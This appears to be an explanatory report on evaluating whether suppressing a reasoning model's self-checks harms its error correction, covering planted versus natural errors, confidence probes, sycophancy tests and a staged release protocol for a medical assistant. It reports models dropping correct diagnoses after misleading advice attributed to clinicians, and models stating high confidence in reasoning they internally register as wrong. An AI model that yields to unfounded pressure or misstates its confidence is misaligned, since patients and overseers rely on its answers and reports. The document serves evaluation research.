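Counting corrections in the reasoning text would have missed most recoveries on GSM8K with planted errors. The models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 openly corrected the mistake less than 6% of the time, but in another 55% to 78% of cases they gave the right final answer after their reasoning ended with a wrong result. Scoring only the final answer can also mislead. When Phan and colleagues ended the reasoning immediately after the planted error, the four models still answered 67% to 81% of the GSM8K questions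 correctly, probably because they could solve such short problems again in the answer itself. A model that no longer checks its reasoning could therefore pass an error-injection test with easy problems, so the test should use problems too long to solve again in the answer.

### A model's own errors

Models recover from planted errors far more often than from their own. In the unaltered runs by Phan and colleagues, a model's reasoning ended in a wrong result but its final answer was right on at most 1.9% of questions.

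The likely reason is that a planted error replaces a step the model would have got right. If a tester writes 158 where the model would have written 168, a recheck will probably produce 168 and expose the mistake. If the model wrote 158 itself, whatever caused the mistake may cause it again when the model rechecks.

Wu, Kapur and colleagues (2025), in *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models*, tried to rule out a simpler explanation, that planted errors just look different. They trained small models on solutions to multiplication problems and 4 × 4 Sudokus in which planted errors came with corrections. For multiplication, their program could reproduce over 95% of the actual mistakes that similar models made. The trained models still recognized planted errors much more often:

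| Model and task | Planted errors recognized | Natural errors recognized |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, Sudoku | 94% | 8% |
| Gemma 3, multiplication | 83% | 20% |
| Qwen2.5, multiplication | 100% | 78% |

The model also didn't always fix the errors it recognized. In the last row, it corrected only 40% of the natural errors, and it sometimes announced a mistake and then repeated it. The models had at most 1.5 billion parameters and the tasks were simple, so the exact rates may not apply to large reasoning models. But the direction of the difference means that a good score on planted errors can overstate how well a model corrects natural ones.

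Theron (2026), in *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens*, describes a way to test natural errors instead:

1. The model attempts each problem eight times, and the tester keeps problems that it solves in some attempts but not others.
2. A stronger model, which has the correct solution, finds the first wrong step in each attempt.
3. The tester cuts the text there and has the model continue under different conditions.

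Theron studied stated confidence in four ordinary language models. At the first wrong step, the models reported an average confidence of 95.1% to 99.9%. When Theron changed the stated confidence at that step to 10%, the share of errors they corrected was 3.7 to 22.5 percentage points higher than when it was set to 95%. The same change after a correct step lowered the success rate by up to 22.8 points. Only 231 of the 2,017 attempts with a wrong step, about 11%, had reached the right answer without help.

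A suppression test would use the normal and suppressed versions of one reasoning model as the conditions in step 3. The main weakness is that the model used to find the errors can make mistakes. Theron used Claude Opus 5.5, which located the first mistake exactly in 85 of 100 faulty solutions and wrongly reported a mistake in 3 of 100 correct ones. Finding the first wrong step is also harder in tasks without a reference solution.

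Once a tester has found a loss of error correction, a control from *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) helps explain it by presenting the same error in the model's own output and in text from a user. Models often correct the user's error but miss their own, which the paper calls the self-correction blind spot. *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation* (2026) reports an average blind-spot rate of 64.5% across 14 open models, and that adding "Wait" after the error reduces this rate by 89.3%. If suppression makes a model miss only its own errors, the model probably still has the knowledge to correct them. Suppression has done more general damage if the model also starts missing users' errors.

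Asking a model how sure it is can't replace these tests. *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Yuan, Su and colleagues, 2026) found that models rated their confidence at 4.55 out of 5 for wrong reasoning and 4.87 for right reasoning, although a probe on their activations could tell the two apart with an AUC of 0.95. Asking the model to revise a finished answer doesn't work either, because the request prompts the check that suppression might have prevented. Many benchmarks test self-correction this way, including most of the methods compared in *Can LLMs Correct Themselves?* (Tie, Yuan and colleagues, 2025).

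### Missing answers

Error injection tests whether a model detects a wrong step, but not whether it detects that a multiple-choice question has no right answer. To test that, a tester can remove the right option from half the questions, as Handler and colleagues did, add "None of the above" to all of them, and compare the normal and suppressed versions of the model on both halves.

Madrid-García, Benavent and colleagues (2026), in *Decision and System One Models in Rheumatology*, show why a test should include both cases where the right answer is missing and cases where it is available. They gave models 70 patient descriptions, each with a list of 5 to 18 possible diagnoses, and in 18 cases the right one wasn't on the list. A small open model called Laya chose "None of the above" in 9 of those 18 cases, more than any other model, but also in 32 of the 52 cases where the right diagnosis was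 listed.

OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol never chose "None of the above" in the 18 cases, even though it was by far the most accurate model on the other 52. Because its score was already zero, this test can't show whether suppression makes the model worse. The study's exam questions are too easy for GPT-6 Sol, which answered 171 of 172 correctly both with reasoning and without it. A test can detect a loss only if the normal version passes often enough for a drop to be visible and still finds some of the questions hard.

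Some answers will also change by chance. When Madrid-García and colleagues ran GPT-6 Sol three times with identical settings, its answer changed in 6 of the 52 cases, though the number of correct answers stayed the same. Testers can run the normal version twice and use the disagreement between those runs as a baseline.

### Late evidence and bad advice

A model also needs to change its diagnosis when a new finding contradicts it, and to keep it when nothing relevant has changed. Fang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested the second ability in *ROUNDS*. They gave seven models 1,035 medical cases piece by piece and asked for a diagnosis after the last finding. They then named a wrong diagnosis, told the model that other people favored it, and asked the model to reconsider. They gave no new medical facts, and the model could decline to give a diagnosis.

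Every model did worse when the advice came from "experienced clinicians" than when it came from neighbors without medical training. After the clinicians' advice, GPT-5-mini replaced 116 correct diagnoses with wrong ones and withdrew another 43 without naming a new one. After the neighbors' advice, it replaced 15 and withdrew 5. Fang and colleagues count these outcomes separately from corrections of wrong diagnoses because final accuracy would combine them.

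A suppressed model might do better on this test merely because it reconsiders less. It would keep more correct diagnoses after misleading advice, but it might also ignore an electrocardiogram that shows a heart attack. Testers therefore need matching cases in which the last message contains a finding that should change the diagnosis. They could base these on the team's earlier experiment, where laboratory results often arrived after the model had answered. In a good result, suppression would neither reduce justified changes of diagnosis nor increase unjustified ones.

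Such tests are easier to mark when they list answer options, but they are also easier to pass. In *ROUNDS*, average accuracy was 76.9% with options and 57.0% without them. Open answers need a grader, though, and the one in this study, GPT-5-mini, was unreliable. Two physicians reviewed a sample and confirmed only 68.7% of the model's accepted matches.

### Severity and the worst of several runs

All these tests can still treat a trivial mistake and a fatal one alike. In NOHARM, a medical benchmark based on real consultations, physicians rated how much good or harm each possible action would do in each case, so a tester can count severe errors separately. It also counts harmful omissions, such as failing to order an electrocardiogram, and these made up most of the errors in its published results. Omissions are particularly relevant to suppression because a final check of the whole answer is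 one of the few chances to notice that something is missing.

HealthBench offers a different kind of safeguard, a worst-of-several-runs score. The model answers each question several times, the tester keeps only its lowest-scoring answer, and the final figure is the average of those lowest scores. This measure makes occasional failures much easier to see. If a model gives a dangerous answer with probability p, the chance of at least one in k independent runs is:

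1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

If a model's chance of failing a single run rises from 2% to 4%, its chance of failing at least once in 16 independent runs rises from 28% to 48%. The worst-of-16 failure rate therefore rises by 20 points when the average failure rate rises by 2.

The worst-case score can improve without the model becoming any safer if suppression turns scattered errors into consistent ones. A model that always fails on one question in 50 and never on the others has the same 2% average error rate as a model whose errors are scattered, but its worst-of-16 error rate is lower, at only 2%. Graders' mistakes also raise the worst-case error rate, because one false alarm in 16 runs is enough to fail a question. Testers should report the average alongside the worst case and use the same number of runs for both versions of the model.

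### Following patients after the answer

Test questions can't include every situation users will bring. Medicine has a method for finding errors that come to light only later. In 2018, Liberman and Newman-Toker proposed searching hospital records for signs that doctors had missed a serious disease. Their method, Symptom-Disease Pair Analysis of Diagnostic Error (SPADE), works in two directions.

Researchers can work backward from patients who had a serious disease, such as a heart attack, and check what doctors had diagnosed in the weeks before. If unusually many had recently gone home with a diagnosis of reflux, doctors may be mistaking heart attacks for reflux. Researchers can also work forward from patients sent home with reflux and count how many later have a heart attack.

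Suppose that of 10,000 patients sent home with a diagnosis of reflux, 30 return with a heart attack in the first 30 days and about 5 in each later 30-day period. Heart attacks unrelated to the visit should occur at a steady rate, so about 5 of the 30 early ones are probably coincidence. The other 25 suggest that doctors missed a heart problem in roughly 1 of every 400 patients. This method avoids much of the hindsight bias in error reviews because no one has to judge the doctors' reasoning.

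A hospital group that runs a medical assistant could do the same by linking the assistant's advice to later diagnoses, with patients' consent. It could also assign users at random to the normal or suppressed version, which isn't possible with SPADE's hospital records. For software, a developer could link each code change to later failures or reversals.

To detect a rise in missed heart attacks from 5 to 8 per 10,000 with the usual 80% power, this method would need about 113,000 people in each group who had received reassuring advice. The records will also miss people who die at home or go to a hospital outside the hospital group, and some patients will ignore bad advice and go to the emergency department anyway. Because this kind of follow-up finds only missed diseases, the hospital would have to count unnecessary emergency visits separately. The method also detects a problem only after it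 has harmed people.

### A protocol for an imagined medical assistant

The following protocol combines these parts. It is a proposal, not an established standard, and its figures are invented. A hospital group's assistant reads patients' messages and advises them to treat themselves at home, book an appointment or seek emergency care. The developer wants to cut the assistant's token use by 30% by suppressing some of its checks.

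Evaluators should set the limits before any testing. A severe error is advice that two clinicians independently judge could lead to death or lasting harm. Tests must show with 95% confidence that the suppressed version makes fewer than 1 severe error per 1,000 dangerous cases. At each level of difficulty, the whole 95% confidence interval for its loss of accuracy must lie at or below 2 percentage points. Token savings can't justify exceeding the severe-error limit, because the computation saved by skipping a check is negligible compared with a death.

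The developer collects 6,000 ordinary cases and divides them into three equal groups, easy, medium and hard, based on how often the normal version solved them in ten earlier runs. The comparison must use new runs. If it reused the earlier ones, the normal version's lucky successes would both place cases in the easy group and raise its score there, so the next version would seem worse even if it were just as good. A separate set contains 7,000 dangerous cases, including many in which the patient leaves out an important symptom.

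**Run both versions on every case.** Each case gets two runs with all checks and one with suppression. The results might look like this:

| Difficulty | Right only with checks | Right only with suppression | Net change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14 | 16 | +0.1 |
| Medium | 62 | 60 | −0.1 |
| Hard | 210 | 120 | −4.5 |

Suppression causes only some of these changes. If the two normal runs on the hard cases also disagree 100 times in each direction, suppression accounts for about 110 lost corrections and 20 avoided harmful reversals. Testers should read a sample of the reasoning to confirm that a check made the difference.

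The easy and medium groups stay within the margin, but the hard group doesn't. If 90% of real messages are easy, 9% medium and 1% hard, overall accuracy would rise by about 0.04 points, so the average alone would not reveal the problem.

To test error correction directly, the developer has both versions of the model continue from 500 of the model's own first errors, 500 planted errors and 500 correct steps. Both versions also answer cases in which a late test result should change the advice or a relative insists on a wrong diagnosis. If recovery falls by more than 5 points, the developer stops the project until it can explain the drop, even if accuracy hasn't changed.

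**Counting severe errors.** If testers find no severe errors, the expected number in a set of this size could still be as high as 3.0, with 95% confidence. That upper limit rises to 4.7 if they find one error and 6.3 if they find two. To meet the limit of 1 in 1,000 with two errors, the developer therefore needs 6,300 cases, or 7,000 if the automated grader catches only 90% of severe errors.

The developer can estimate that 90% by planting errors for the grader as well. *Does CoT-Pass@k Really Check the CoT?* (2026) altered 720 solutions, making only the reasoning wrong in some and only the final answer wrong in others, to show whether a grader assesses the reasoning or just looks at the answer. To adapt this design for the assistant, testers would plant dangerous advice after sound reasoning, and remove a vital warning from otherwise good advice. Clinicians would then read every answer that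 the grader flags and a random sample of the rest.

The normal version has to meet the same limit. The results of Handler and colleagues suggest that it may well fail, which would be a more urgent problem for the developer than token costs.

In this example, the assistant should keep all its checks for hard cases, but it can't know in advance which messages are hard, so it needs a rule for when to suppress checks based on the message itself. For instance, it could keep every check when a message mentions chest pain, breathing trouble, pregnancy, a young child or a change of medicine. The developer then has to repeat the tests with the rule in place, because it could miss some hard cases, such as a man having a heart attack who writes only about indigestion.

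**The release proceeds in stages.** At first, both versions answer every message, but patients see only the normal version's advice, and clinicians review cases where the two disagree. Next, the suppressed version answers 1% of patients, chosen at random, then 10%, then 50%. Each stage lasts at least 60 days, to leave time for 30 days of follow-up. Any severe error triggers a review, and a second severe error from the same cause returns all patients to the normal version.

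The early stages can't replace the tests. If the assistant advises 20,000 people a day to stay at home, the 1% stage adds 200 a day to the suppressed group, which would take about a year and a half to reach 113,000. At 50%, it would take less than two weeks. Only the later stages can detect a small rise in missed heart attacks, so the severe-error test has to rule out large increases before any patient sees the suppressed version's advice.

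After full release, a random 5% of patients continue to get the version with all its checks. The developer uses them as a comparison group when the underlying model or its effort level changes, because a suppression method that was harmless on one model may remove useful checks from the next.
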